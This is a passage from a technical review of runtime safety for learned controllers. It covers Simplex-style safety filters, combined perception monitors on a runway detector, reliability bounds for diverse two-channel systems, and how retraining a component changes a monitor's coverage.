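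All three also need to measure the current state. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that safety filters can chatter, switching rapidly between intervening and not intervening, and that methods that compute reachable states during operation need a lot of processing power. It recommends Simplex for systems with limited computing resources, but cautions that the switch can only be as good as the description of the states from which the backup can recover.

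### What the guarantee depends on

A proof of safety holds for the engineers' model of the car. Suppose a filter applies full braking when the measured gap is 26.25 metres. The next table shows what happens if the measurement or the model is wrong.

| Situation | Actual gap when the filter acts (m) | Distance needed (m) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as assumed | 26.25 | 26.25 | Stops just in time |
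| Perception overstates the gap by 10% | 23.9 | 26.25 | Hits the obstacle at 5.4 m/s |
| The road halves the braking to 3 m/s² | 26.25 | 45 | Hits it at 10.6 m/s |
| Both | 23.9 | 45 | Hits it at 11.3 m/s |

In every row, the filter behaves as its designers proved it would. They could allow for both errors by making it act at 49.5 metres, but on a dry road with accurate perception, it would then interrupt the learned controller at almost twice the necessary distance.

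Luckcuck (2021), in *Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*, calls the difference between a design-time model and the real world the reality gap. A monitor can detect this gap. If the model predicts 6 m/s² of braking and the car measures 3, the filter should assume a longer stopping distance. This works only if the car discovers the slippery road during gentle braking, before it has to brake in an emergency. Könighofer and colleagues describe a related method, Justified Speculative Control, which restricts an agent to actions proven safe until the environment stops behaving as the proof assumed. After that, the agent may take unsafe actions.

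The backup must also be safe in every state in which the switch might activate it. Braking in a straight line protects against a stationary obstacle ahead, but stopping can itself cause harm, as it did when the traffic lights went dark in San Francisco. Braking can also come too late. If another car pulls in 20 metres ahead and stops, a car travelling at 15 m/s is already in an unrecoverable state, because it cannot brake in time to avoid a collision. Designers have to either include such manoeuvres in the model and keep the car slow enough to avoid a collision, or exclude them from the guarantee.

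Finally, the backup needs time to act. Sha says engineers must verify that faults in the unverified software cannot corrupt the backup and that the backup always runs on schedule. Both properties are at risk when the backup shares a computer with the unverified software. If a large neural network delays the filter by 0.2 seconds, the car in the example travels another 3 metres, which is more than the distance it loses through the 10% error in the gap.

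### Filters that share the model's perception

A filter that uses the planner's learned detector to measure the gap inherits the detector's errors, as the Cruise car's fallback did. If the detector misses a pedestrian, the filter treats the road as empty and allows the car to accelerate, even if its mathematics is sound.

*Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) analyses which information a safety layer may share with the learned software. It proves that the safety layer must not use the output of anything upstream of the component it checks. For example, if a learned program cleans up the sensor data before object detection and the safety layer uses the cleaned data, one mistake in cleaning can hide an obstacle from both the detector and the safety layer.

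Their safety layer has its own obstacle detector, which applies geometry to laser measurements and contains no learned parts. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* if

*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

where *k* and *b* depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With the invented values *k* = 0.01 and *b* = 0.1 metres, it will detect an obstacle 50 centimetres high from 40 metres away and one 30 centimetres high from 20 metres away. A car with the brakes from the example could then safely drive at up to 19 m/s if all obstacles were at least 50 centimetres high, but only at about 13 m/s if some were as low as 30.

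Bansal and colleagues tested this in simulation by making the learned software ignore a stationary obstacle. With the obstacle in the car's lane, the car crashed in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. The protected car never finished the route, but the simulation ended each run as soon as the car stopped. In a separate simulator, the safety layer sent the obstacle's position to a planner that could use it to choose a new path, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

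When the obstacle was in the next lane, the safety layer could not tell that it was out of the way, and only one car in ten finished. Bansal and colleagues then let the safety layer use the learned software's estimate of the lane boundaries, and seven in ten finished, still without a collision. They argue that this sharing is acceptable because lane detection and obstacle detection do not feed into each other, and because a car that misjudges its lane is in danger anyway.

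One weakness of the argument is that both outputs in the test came from one neural network processing the same camera and laser data, so a single fault could both hide an obstacle and shift the lane boundary. The paper's own formulas show how such a double failure affects accident risk. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 20% of the time, a missed obstacle alone does so 50% of the time, and a lane error misleads the safety layer half the time. If both detections fail, the risk is 60% without a safety layer, 20% with a fully separate one, and 40% with one that uses the shared lane estimate.

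The separate detector protects against errors in the learned software but not against a faulty laser scanner, because the learned software and the safety layer use the same scanner. Bansal and colleagues assume that the sensors work and that all obstacles are stationary. A second distance sensor of another type, such as radar, would protect against some scanner faults. The filter could act on the smaller of the two measured gaps, so one overstated reading would no longer cause a collision. However, it would brake unnecessarily whenever either sensor reported too small a gap. Conditions that affect both sensors, such as heavy rain, could still cause the filter to fail.

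### AutoAgent0: fewer collisions, but some cars get stuck

Zheng and colleagues base the runtime layer of their proposed stack on Simplex. *AutoAgent0* (2026) tests a looser version of the idea on driving networks. A separate detection module describes the scene from camera and laser data. Fixed rules then check the network's proposed paths against that description for collisions, departures from the road and lack of progress. If no path passes, a vision-language model chooses a manoeuvre, such as creeping forward, steering around an obstacle or reversing. The same rules check the new path, and if they reject it, the model can use the reasons to try again. If nothing passes, the car brakes.

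Nobody has proved that these manoeuvres are safe in every state, so the evidence comes from simulated drives. The main benchmark, Fail2Drive, contains ordinary routes and versions of them with unusual hazards. The table shows how each part of the system changed the results of the driving network SparseDriveV2.

| Setup | Successful routes | Collisions per 100 routes |
|---|---|---|
| Driving network alone | 63.4% | 44.5 |
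| Adding the rule check | 60.0% | 9.5 |
| Also adding the improved scene description | 74.0% | 5.0 |
| Also adding recovery manoeuvres | 83.4% | 14.5 |
| Full system with perfect scene information | 90.3% | 11.0 |

The rule check alone prevented 79% of the collisions but slightly lowered the success rate, because when the rules rejected every path, the car could only brake. Recovery manoeuvres got many cars moving again but nearly tripled the number of collisions compared with braking alone. Some cars that avoided a collision still ended up at a standstill, most often where they had to steer around something in a tight space and no manoeuvre passed the check.

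Better perception would help, since perfect scene information raised the success rate by another 7 points. But even with perfect information there were 11 collisions per 100 routes, so the checking rules or the manoeuvres must also have let some collisions happen.

The success rate rose from 32.0% to 69.0% for UniAD, a weaker network, but only from 85.0% to 90.3% for BridgeDrive, a stronger one. BridgeDrive had less room to improve, and the check probably also shared some of its errors, because the detection module is built on BridgeDrive's own detector.

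Simpler filters did worse than no filter on this benchmark. On 160 routes, SparseDriveV2 succeeded on 63.8% by itself, 55.6% with a safe-distance rule, 48.8% with a filter that adjusted only its speed, and 46.3% with an uncertainty monitor. The full AutoAgent0 system reached 83.8%. The comparison put the simpler filters at a disadvantage, because they could replace the network's path only with one with a higher overall score. In one scene, animals on the road triggered the safe-distance rule's braking command, but the network's plan scored higher and the car hit the animals. In another, the uncertainty warning did not last for the three updates needed to trigger braking, and the car hit a pedestrian.

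The main drawback of AutoAgent0 is its delay. The vision-language model, Claude Opus 5, took a median of 4.7 seconds to answer a request, and the simulator was paused meanwhile. A real car at 15 m/s would travel 70 metres in that time, but it needs to start braking at 26.25 metres. *AutoAgent0* therefore states that its results do not show that the system would protect a car during such a delay on a real road. Checking a batch of paths against the rules took only about 0.08 seconds, so a real car could use the rules and automatic braking for emergencies and consult the language model once it has stopped. On a second benchmark, the success rate rose from 48.8% to 63.6%, but the comfort score fell from 93.4 to 76.0.

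### GURU: Simplex at several levels

In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) extend Simplex from one controller to a hierarchy of learned agents. Their company, MSBAI, develops the system for engineering simulations, space operations and the control of groups of aircraft. Planning agents make long-range forecasts and plans, action agents turn the plans into specific decisions, and navigation agents operate the software or equipment.

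These agents only propose actions. A rules engine, acting as the switch, checks every important action against hard limits, including the units of each number. A tested physical calculation or algorithm, such as a fluid-dynamics solver or an aircraft's collision-avoidance program, then makes the final decision. Language models translate people's instructions and help them review evidence, but have no control over these decisions. An action that violates a limit is rejected, however well it scores on other criteria. In the AutoAgent0 comparison, the safe-distance rule could not block actions in this way when the animals crossed the road.

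The clearest results are for simulations of airflow around aircraft. On shapes new to the system, the share of simulations that reached a stable solution rose from under 1% to 74%, in 100 cases with one attempt each. Removing the rules engine lowered the score for how well the simulation captured the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's surface by 13 percentage points. Giving agents specialised training and access to a store of technical knowledge raised their success rate at operating visualisation software from 55% to 75%. A learned forecasting model combined with a validated orbit calculation scored highest of five methods for judging the risk of collisions in orbit.

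The computing demands can be high, and some training ran on 8,000 nodes of the Aurora supercomputer. Each application also needs its own rules and a trusted physical reference, but such a reference may not exist for a task such as recognising a pedestrian.

These scores measure how much useful work the system completes, not how many accidents the rules prevent. Grosvenor and colleagues say the applications are not equally mature as evidence for certification, and that parts of the planned nuclear reactor control are still research goals. Airflow simulation is also an easy place to test a filter. A rejected action wastes only computing time, and the solver can take as long as it needs, whereas the switch in the braking car has to decide within a tenth of a second.

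## Combining several monitors: measured gains and what probability allows

No trusted physical calculation can confirm that a detector has found the runway in a picture, so engineers have to combine monitors that each catch only some of the errors. They then need to know how many errors get past all the monitors and how much they can claim about errors too rare to count in a test.

### Three monitors on one runway detector

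Dario and colleagues measured such a combination. Their detector was YOLOv5-n, a network small enough to run on board. They trained it only on the 64% of the original collection that lay inside the stated envelope. Images of the same runway are very similar, so they split the collection by runway, with 22 runways for training and 5 for tuning. They tested it on 2,212 computer-generated images of 79 other runways, including some images from outside the envelope.

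An image had to pass three monitors in a row:

- The envelope monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with the approach cone.
- The input monitor rejected images with extreme brightness, saturation, entropy or edge strength compared with the training images.
- The model monitor compared activations near the detector's output with boxes built from its correct detections in training.

The first two run before the detector, which saves computation. The order doesn't affect which images are kept, because a single rejection discards an image.

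| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| Envelope | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Input | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Model | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| Envelope and input | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Envelope and model | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 |
| Input and model | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Without monitors, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the images. This does not quite match the reported recall of 0.781, which implies at least 21.9% because every image contains exactly one runway. With all three monitors, the system rejects 97 of the 202 errors in every 1,000 images and lets 105 through. It also rejects 311 correct results and keeps 487.

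### Independent misses and a small improvement

The table allows two calculations that Dario and colleagues do not make. One concerns how much the monitors overlap. The envelope monitor alone lets through 77% of the errors, and the other two let through 80% each. If they missed errors independently, the residual hazard would be

0.202 × 0.77 × 0.80 × 0.80 ≈ 0.100

The observed value of 0.105 is higher by only about a dozen images. The monitors therefore catch mostly different errors, which supports treating them as three separate kinds.

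The other calculation is the error rate among the images the system accepts. It accepts 59.2% of the images, and its results are wrong for 0.105 / 0.592 = 17.7% of those, compared with 20.2% without monitors. Rejecting the same number of images at random would have lowered the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.120, and the monitors lowered it to 0.105. About 85% of the reduction therefore came from using fewer images, and about 15% from rejecting images on which the system was more likely to be wrong.

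These two results are compatible because monitors that rejected images at random would also miss errors independently of each other. Independence helps only when each monitor separates errors from correct results, and two of the three barely did. With random rejection, about 20% of rejected images would be errors. The actual share was 22% for the envelope monitor, 21% for the input monitor and 38% for the model monitor. Dropping the input monitor gives practically the same error rate among accepted images, 17.6%, and keeps 72% of the images instead of 59%.

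The loss of availability includes images from outside the envelope, but the trade-off is much the same without them. The detector is wrong on 19.6% of the images that pass the envelope monitor. The other two monitors reject a quarter of these images, which lowers the error rate to 17.7%.

A short formula shows what would help more. For monitors that act independently, each one changes the odds of an error, meaning the ratio of wrong to correct results, by the factor

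(share of errors it accepts) / (share of correct results it accepts)

The model monitor, the best of the three, accepts 80% of the errors and 92% of the correct results, a ratio of 0.87. Reducing the error rate from 20.2% to 1% would take 24 independent monitors of that quality, which together would discard 87% of the correct results. A single monitor that accepted 5% of the errors and 95% of the correct results would reduce the error rate to 1.3%. Improving one monitor can therefore help far more than adding several weak ones.

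Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate their scheme, so better monitors may give better results. They conclude that the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use.

### What happened on damaged images

In a second experiment, they altered all the test images in 15 ways, using five kinds of damage at three strengths each. The aircraft's recorded position stayed the same, so the envelope monitor could not detect the damage, and they tested only the other two monitors. The table gives the results at medium strength, as shares of all images.

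| Damage | Detector wrong | Errors caught by input monitor | Errors caught by model monitor | Residual hazard with both | Availability cost of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too bright | 0.451 | 0.446 | 0.128 | 0.005 | 0.539 |
| Out of focus | 0.421 | 0.421 | 0.094 | 0.000 | 0.579 |
| Fog | 0.261 | 0.199 | 0.057 | 0.050 | 0.602 |
| Frosted blur | 0.386 | 0.060 | 0.062 | 0.275 | 0.214 |
| Random noise | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.037 | 0.000 | 0.400 |

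The input monitor had added very little on the ordinary images, but it contributed most here. In 5 of the 15 conditions it rejected every image. The written envelope allows only clear daylight, so the system should not operate in fog at all, and rejecting fog images is appropriate even when the detector could have classified many of them correctly. In medium fog, the detector was still right on 74% of the images, and the two monitors discarded 81%. The input monitor was in effect checking the weather, which the envelope monitor could not do.

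Under frosted blur, the detector's error rate almost doubled, yet the input monitor caught only 16% of the errors. With both monitors running, 41% of the accepted results were wrong, slightly more than the 39% without any monitor.

The model monitor did worst on noisy images. At the highest noise level, it rejected 46% of the correct results but only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it examines the activations behind each box the detector draws. When noise hides the runway and the detector draws no box, the monitor has nothing to examine and the image passes.

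The value of each monitor thus depends on the mixture of conditions. Engineers who saw only the first experiment might remove the input monitor, while those who saw only the second might remove the model monitor. To choose between the monitors, they need to know how often the aircraft will encounter each kind of damage, which they cannot learn from a test set that contains equal numbers of each.

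### Why failure rates do not simply multiply

At error rates of 10% or 20%, a few thousand images are enough to measure a combination directly, but safety targets are often far too strict for this. The alternative is to multiply the separate error rates, which is correct only if the monitor is as good on the cases where the detector fails as it is on average. If that holds, a detector that fails once in 1,000 cases and a monitor that misses one failure in 1,000 will together produce one undetected failure in a million cases.

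Detectors' failures are usually not independent, because some inputs are hard for all of them. Suppose that 1% of images are hard, and that two detectors each fail on 10% of the hard images and 0.1% of the easy ones. Suppose also that their failures are independent on any particular image. Each detector then fails on about 0.2% of all images, and multiplying the two rates predicts that both will fail on about 4 images in a million. But both fail on 1% of the hard images, which is 100 in a million overall, so the true rate is about 25 times the product. When the first detector fails, the image is more likely to be hard, so the second is more likely to fail too.

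Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula for two such parts, which they call channels:

P(both fail) = *p*_A × *p*_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

*p*_A and *p*_B are the average failure rates, and θ_A and θ_B describe how difficult each input is for each channel. The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both channels, and it would be zero if the two difficulties were unrelated. Engineers rarely know the covariance. In experiments with conventional software, programs written by different teams for the same task also did not fail independently.

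Neural networks show the same effect. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. Even when the two networks had different training images, structures and starting weights, their errors had a correlation of 0.58. Each network was wrong about 10% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 1.1% of the letters, but this correlation implies about 6.5%.

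Training the networks on separate data reduced the correlation somewhat, while changing their structure or starting weights made almost no difference. Penalizing shared errors during training could remove the correlation on average, but it made the individual networks worse. Showing the networks an object from different directions, to imitate different sensors, worked better, but not well enough to treat the networks as independent. The networks were small and the pictures were simple, so the exact figures may not carry over to a camera and a radar on a car.

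Even a weak correlation spoils the multiplication when failures are rare. For two channels with the same small failure rate *p* and correlation ρ, Gottschalk and colleagues use the approximation

P(both fail) ≈ ρ*p* + *p*²

If each channel fails with probability *p* = 10⁻⁴ and the failures are uncorrelated, both fail together once in 100 million cases. With a correlation of ρ = 0.01, both fail about once in a million cases, so adding the second channel cuts the failure rate only about a hundredfold instead of ten-thousandfold.

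Engineers also can't easily show that the correlation between the two channels is small enough. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ directly with 95% confidence takes about 300 million test cases without a failure. Testing two channels for rates of 10⁻⁴ takes only about 37,000 cases each. But by Gottschalk and colleagues' formula, showing that the correlation is no larger than 10⁻⁴ takes about 270 million cases, which removes almost the whole saving. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) therefore requires developers who divide a safety target between channels to verify that the channels are independent or include the dependence in their statistics.

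A second channel can still be useful. Littlewood and Rushby point to Airbus flight controls, where the systems that use differently designed software have apparently had no critical failure. It is also encouraging that the three runway monitors are nearly independent, perhaps because they use different information. But each of them misses about four errors in five, so their near-independence cannot show that much better monitors would rarely fail on the same images.

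### A bound for a channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a case in which multiplying probabilities is justified. Their example is the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim it has no faults. The regulator accepted a claim that it fails on at most one demand in 1,000, where a demand is an occasion when the reactor must shut down. The backup is hard-wired and so simple that it might have no design faults.

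Call the complex system A and the simple one B. Here "perfect" means that B never fails in a way that matters for safety, however long it operates. Let *p*_A be the probability that A fails on a random demand, and *p*_B the probability that B is imperfect. The argument then takes three steps:

1. The system fails only if A and B both fail. A perfect B never fails, so P(system fails) ≤ P(A fails and B is imperfect).
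2. Whether B is imperfect was settled when engineers built it, and is the same for every demand. Once *p*_A is known, B's imperfection therefore gives no further information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
3. The two events are thus independent, and P(system fails) ≤ *p*_A × *p*_B.

The second step avoids the problem of hard inputs because an *imperfection* in B is not evidence about the current demand, whereas a *failure* of B would suggest that the demand is hard and that A is therefore more likely to fail. The step requires the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does.

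If A fails once in 1,000 demands and there is a 1% chance that B is imperfect, the bound is

10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵

or one failure in 100,000 demands. No one has to estimate a covariance. A can also be a learned component, since the argument uses only its failure rate.

However, assessors do not know *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and a reason to doubt one can be a reason to doubt the other. If A fails in a test because engineers misunderstood what the reactor needs, B may rest on the same misunderstanding. Littlewood and Rushby add a term *C* for such common causes, which makes the bound approximately *C* + *p*_A × *p*_B. They suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value for *C*, so the example gives 2 × 10⁻⁵. Improving both channels to 10⁻⁴ would reduce the product to 10⁻⁸, but the total would still be about 10⁻⁵, so any significant further improvement would have to come from reducing the common causes.

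Many monitors do not duplicate the main system and can only raise an alarm. For these, the same reasoning gives a rate of undetected failures of at most

*M* + *F*_A × *p*_B

where *F*_A is the failure rate of the monitored system and *M* covers shared parts such as sensors. A component that fails once in 1,000 hours, with a monitor that has one chance in 1,000 of being imperfect, would have an undetected failure at most once in a million hours, apart from *M*.

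False alarms can make that last term larger. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but its warning had no effect unless both main fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Making the warning depend on the computers it was supposed to check removed much of the protection that a separate device offers.

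### Why learned monitors fall outside the bound

A claim that a program may be perfect needs strong evidence, such as a precise specification, a design simple enough to analyse fully and a proof that the program meets the specification. A single failure in testing refutes the claim. A learned monitor has no complete specification, and its designers normally expect it to make some mistakes. The model monitor on the runway images let through 80% of the errors, so its probability of imperfection is 1. The bound then becomes *p*_A × 1, so the monitor does not lower it, even though it catches some errors.

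Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, therefore claim possible perfection only for guards without learned parts. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also keeps machine learning out of the guards in its example. It explains that a guard needs stronger assurance than the learned sensor it protects against, and that learned parts could make the guard's behaviour impossible to verify.

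Conventional programming does not make a monitor perfect at finding errors either. The envelope monitor consists of a few comparisons, and engineers could prove that it always rejects an aircraft outside the approach cone. It still missed 77% of the detector's errors, because most of them occurred inside the cone.

In 1997, an American Airlines Airbus A300 stalled and began rolling rapidly. A monitor treated roll rates above 40° per second as impossible and flagged a faulty data connection. The automatic reset that followed blanked the pilots' main displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor had worked exactly as specified, but the roll rates were real. Littlewood and Rushby conclude that the link between a monitored property and the danger it stands for varies from case to case, so engineers can assign that link a reliability but cannot call it perfect.

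Simple, verifiable monitors can support the bound, but they often cannot recognise the errors that matter. Bansal and colleagues call the limited performance of such monitors a major bottleneck, so they let a safety layer use some learned outputs. The bound works best where a simple measurement is closely tied to the danger, such as a laser reading of the distance to an obstacle, and worst where the monitor has to judge what a picture shows.

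### Replacing perfection with a very small failure rate

Perfection is also hard to establish by testing, since a program with a tiny failure rate will pass the same tests. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, therefore require only that channel B be "quasi-perfect", meaning it fails on at most a fraction ε of demands. For a reactor with two demands a year over 50 years, ε = 10⁻⁴ would give a 99% chance that channel B never fails during the reactor's life.

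If *p*_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

P(system fails) ≤ ε(1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The first term covers a quasi-perfect B, which can still fail with probability ε. The second covers any other B, which is again assumed to fail whenever A does. With ε = 10⁻⁷, *p*_A = 10⁻⁵ and *p*_B = 10⁻², the result is 1.99 × 10⁻⁷. Setting ε to zero gives the earlier bound.

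The benefit appears after very long testing. In an illustrative calculation with ε = 10⁻⁶, Zhao and colleagues made the most pessimistic assumptions consistent with an assessor's limited prior beliefs. The table gives upper bounds on the probability that each description of B is false.

| Demands without a failure | Not perfect | Not quasi-perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.765 | 0.765 |
| 100,000 | 0.760 | 0.741 |
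| 10 million | 0.760 | 0.00014 |

Ten million successes rule out most failure rates above one in a million, but they can never rule out every smaller one.

Doubts about the inputs also carry over to the result. If assessors are 95% confident in the value for *p*_A and 95% confident in the value for *p*_B, they can be only 90% confident in the result. The failure probability averaged over all possibilities can be much higher than that result, because the system might always fail if the values are wrong. With only those two 95% claims, the guaranteed upper limit on this average is about 0.05. It falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶ if the assessors are also certain that *p*_A is below 10⁻³ and *p*_B is below 10⁻¹.

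A learned monitor could in principle be quasi-perfect, since quasi-perfection tolerates rare failures, but the evidence for it would be hard to get. For a runway monitor, the relevant demands are approaches on which the detector goes wrong. Zhao and colleagues require demands to be independent, so each approach would count once, however many images the camera took. To support ε = 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, the monitor would have to catch the error on every one of about 30,000 such approaches, in conditions that represent real use. Dario and colleagues' ordinary test set contains about 450 images that the detector gets wrong, and their three monitors together missed more than half of them.

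## How changing one protection weakens or strengthens another

A monitor's measured coverage applies only to the version of the component that engineers tested it with. Developers often retrain learned components, and they also narrow operating limits, add rules and update filters. Each change alters the errors that reach the other protections, so a monitor can become less effective even if nobody changes it.

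### A safer driver and a less safe car

Engineers can badly misjudge how often a retrained driver will crash with a safety monitor in place if they rely on the monitor's coverage from before the retraining. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli, 2022) showed this in a driving simulator. It tested a shortcut that multiplies the new driver's crash rate by the share of crashes that the monitor failed to prevent when its coverage was first measured. If the shortcut were reliable, engineers would not have to measure the monitor's coverage again after each retraining.

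The experiment used copies of a neural network that controlled the whole car, one saved at each of five stages of training. The monitor stayed the same throughout and contained no learned parts. It used a laser scanner (lidar), which the network did not use, to estimate the distance and relative speed of objects ahead, and braked if a collision was close.

Each copy drove 2,400 scenarios, made up of 150 trips at four levels of traffic, with four random variations of each combination. Terrosi and colleagues first ran every trip without the monitor until the car crashed or arrived. They then replayed the recorded actions with the monitor, but let it brake only in the last two seconds before the crash, because an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and prevented the crash by luck. The table compares the drivers from stages 2 and 5.

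| Traffic | Driver alone, crashes per km | Monitor coverage | Driver with monitor, crashes per km |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice as many of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

With twice as many vehicles, the later driver crashed 26% less often without the monitor but 18% more often with it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the crash rate with the monitor rose from 0.154 to 0.174 per kilometre. The shortcut, using the coverage measured at stage 2, would have predicted 0.107.

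Terrosi and colleagues attribute the lower coverage to a change in the mix of hazards. The driver learned to handle many of the situations where the monitor used to help, and those that remained were harder for the monitor. This explains why coverage fell, but removing easy hazards cannot by itself make the total rise. If, for illustration, the monitor prevents 90% of easy crashes and 30% of hard ones, the figures for doubled vehicle traffic imply the following numbers per 100 kilometres.

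| | Stage 2 | Stage 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Easy crashes without the monitor | 52 | 25.5 |
| Hard crashes without the monitor | 17 | 25.5 |
| Crashes that the monitor fails to prevent | 17 | 20 |

If training had removed only easy crashes, the number in the last row would have fallen to about 15. Unless the rise was due to chance, the later driver must have caused more crashes of some kind that the monitor handles poorly. Retraining sometimes creates new failures. In *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2024), a network that steers an aircraft along a runway was retrained on its known failures and then performed better in some situations and worse in others.

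The simulated car was very immature and crashed every two or three kilometres even at stage 5. Terrosi and colleagues therefore present their result as proof that the effect can occur, not as evidence of how common it is in real cars. In their set-up, emergency braking could prevent accidents but never cause them. They also give no margins of error. If nearly every run ended in a crash and the runs were independent, the drop in coverage is far too large to be chance, but the 18% rise alone could be. The rise appeared at all four levels of traffic, which is more convincing. Training still helped overall, since the average rate with the monitor was 0.256 at stage 1.

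They conclude that developers must test the driver and monitor together whenever the driver changes. A proven safety filter is less sensitive to such changes, because its guarantee does not depend on which mistakes the component makes. The simulated monitor had no such proof and never prevented more than 76% of the crashes.

### When fewer failures outweigh lower coverage

A robot experiment found a similar loss of coverage with a better outcome, though it was not a replication. In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated a robot arm that places a small cube in a tray. After each attempt, a vision-language model judged from one camera image whether the arm had succeeded. This model never changed and had no influence on the robot's training, which used only attempts that the simulator confirmed as successes.

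| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attempts | 66.8% | 97.0% |
| Attempts that end with the arm still holding the cube above the tray floor | 15.9% | 1.8% |
| Share of these failures that the judge accepts as successes | 31.1% | 50.0% |
| Accepted failures of this kind, as a share of all attempts | 5.0% | 0.9% |

The tray's rim explains much of the change. The low camera can see the gap when the arm holds the cube above the rim, but the rim hides it when the cube is lower. In a separate test, the judge accepted none of 160 failures above the rim and 148 of 160 below it. After training, a larger share of the remaining failures was below the rim.

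In both experiments, the share of failures that the monitor missed grew by a factor of about 1.6. The simulated driver's crashes fell by 26%, so the number of missed crashes rose by 18% (0.74 × 1.6 ≈ 1.18). The robot's failures of this kind fell by 89%, so the number missed fell by more than 80%. A better component makes the whole system safer as long as its failures fall by a larger factor than the monitor's miss rate rises.

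Guan and colleagues measured this effect for one task, one judge and one camera position. More than half of the increase in the miss rate also appeared when they refitted the robot's settings to all attempts, including failures, so that part came from the fitting procedure rather than from learning to succeed. They recommend testing a monitor on the failures that the improved system still produces, but these become scarce as the system improves. In their experiment, 10,000 attempts after the start of training produced only 175 failures of this kind.

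### Training with a safety filter

Developers can also train an agent with a safety filter in place. The agent can then explore without accidents, but it may never learn to avoid the actions the filter corrects.

In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents in simulation and tested them with the filter on and off. The agents had to balance a pendulum or bring a spacecraft in slowly to dock. During training, some agents received a penalty whenever the filter intervened. The table gives success rates for one training algorithm and one type of Simplex filter, with ten agents per row.

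| Task | Penalty for interventions | Filter on | Filter off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | With or without | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents sometimes come to depend on the filter, and chance differences between training runs affect whether they do. Penalizing the agent when the filter intervenes makes dependence less likely, probably because the agent otherwise has little reason to slow down before the filter makes it. The agents that worked most reliably without a filter had trained without one and received penalties for breaking the safety limits. Training this way is possible in a simulator, but not where a crash would injure someone. For those cases, they recommend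 training with a filter and penalizing the agent for interventions.

*FAITH* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studies agents with a filter that corrects their actions and stays in place after training. The agents learn from the results of the corrected actions, so they can choose actions that need less correction. In a simulated driving task, they scored 19.20 on average and were always safe. With the filter in place but no learning from its corrections, the score fell to 8.96, and 98.4% of runs were safe. A simulated humanoid robot trained with the filter avoided protected areas in 99.95% of walks, compared with 80.37% without a filter, and achieved 97% of the unfiltered robot's task score. The filter is learned and has no formal guarantee, and the tests on a real robot were demonstrations without statistics.

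*Learning When to Act* (Haroon, Rodríguez-Seda and colleagues, 2026) found a similar benefit for controllers that should send as few commands as possible. On three simulated machines, removing the filter shortened the average time between commands by a factor of 1.27 to 1.84. The penalty for interventions was removed at the same time, so the result does not separate the two effects. It also covers only machines that must stay near a known point of balance.

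Training an agent with a safety filter is worthwhile if the same filter will always run in operation. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) calls this match critical, since the agent learns to cooperate with the filter. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, such a filter need not lower the best performance an agent can reach. But *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) points out that the agent does not inherit the filter's guarantee, so developers must keep the filter running after training.

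An agent that depends on its filter also makes the system less protected than it appears. If the filter's computer fails during a docking, an agent with a 34% success rate is a poor backup, so the system needs a fallback that requires neither the agent nor the filter. This is an inference from the docking results, and it suggests that developers should always test an agent with the filter off, even if they never plan to operate it that way.

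A filter that remains in place can become outdated. *Keeping Shielded Data-Driven Controllers Safe Under System Evolution via Model Consistency* (Stolz, Lüntzel and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated vehicle driving to a goal among ten obstacles, with a filter designed for a fixed mass and braking force. Weaker brakes or a heavier vehicle led to collisions. Updating these values in the filter eliminated the collisions in every setting tested, but with weak brakes the filter intervened more often. Retraining the agent for the updated filter made little difference in many settings, perhaps because the task was simple.

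### Fewer errors make each alarm less informative

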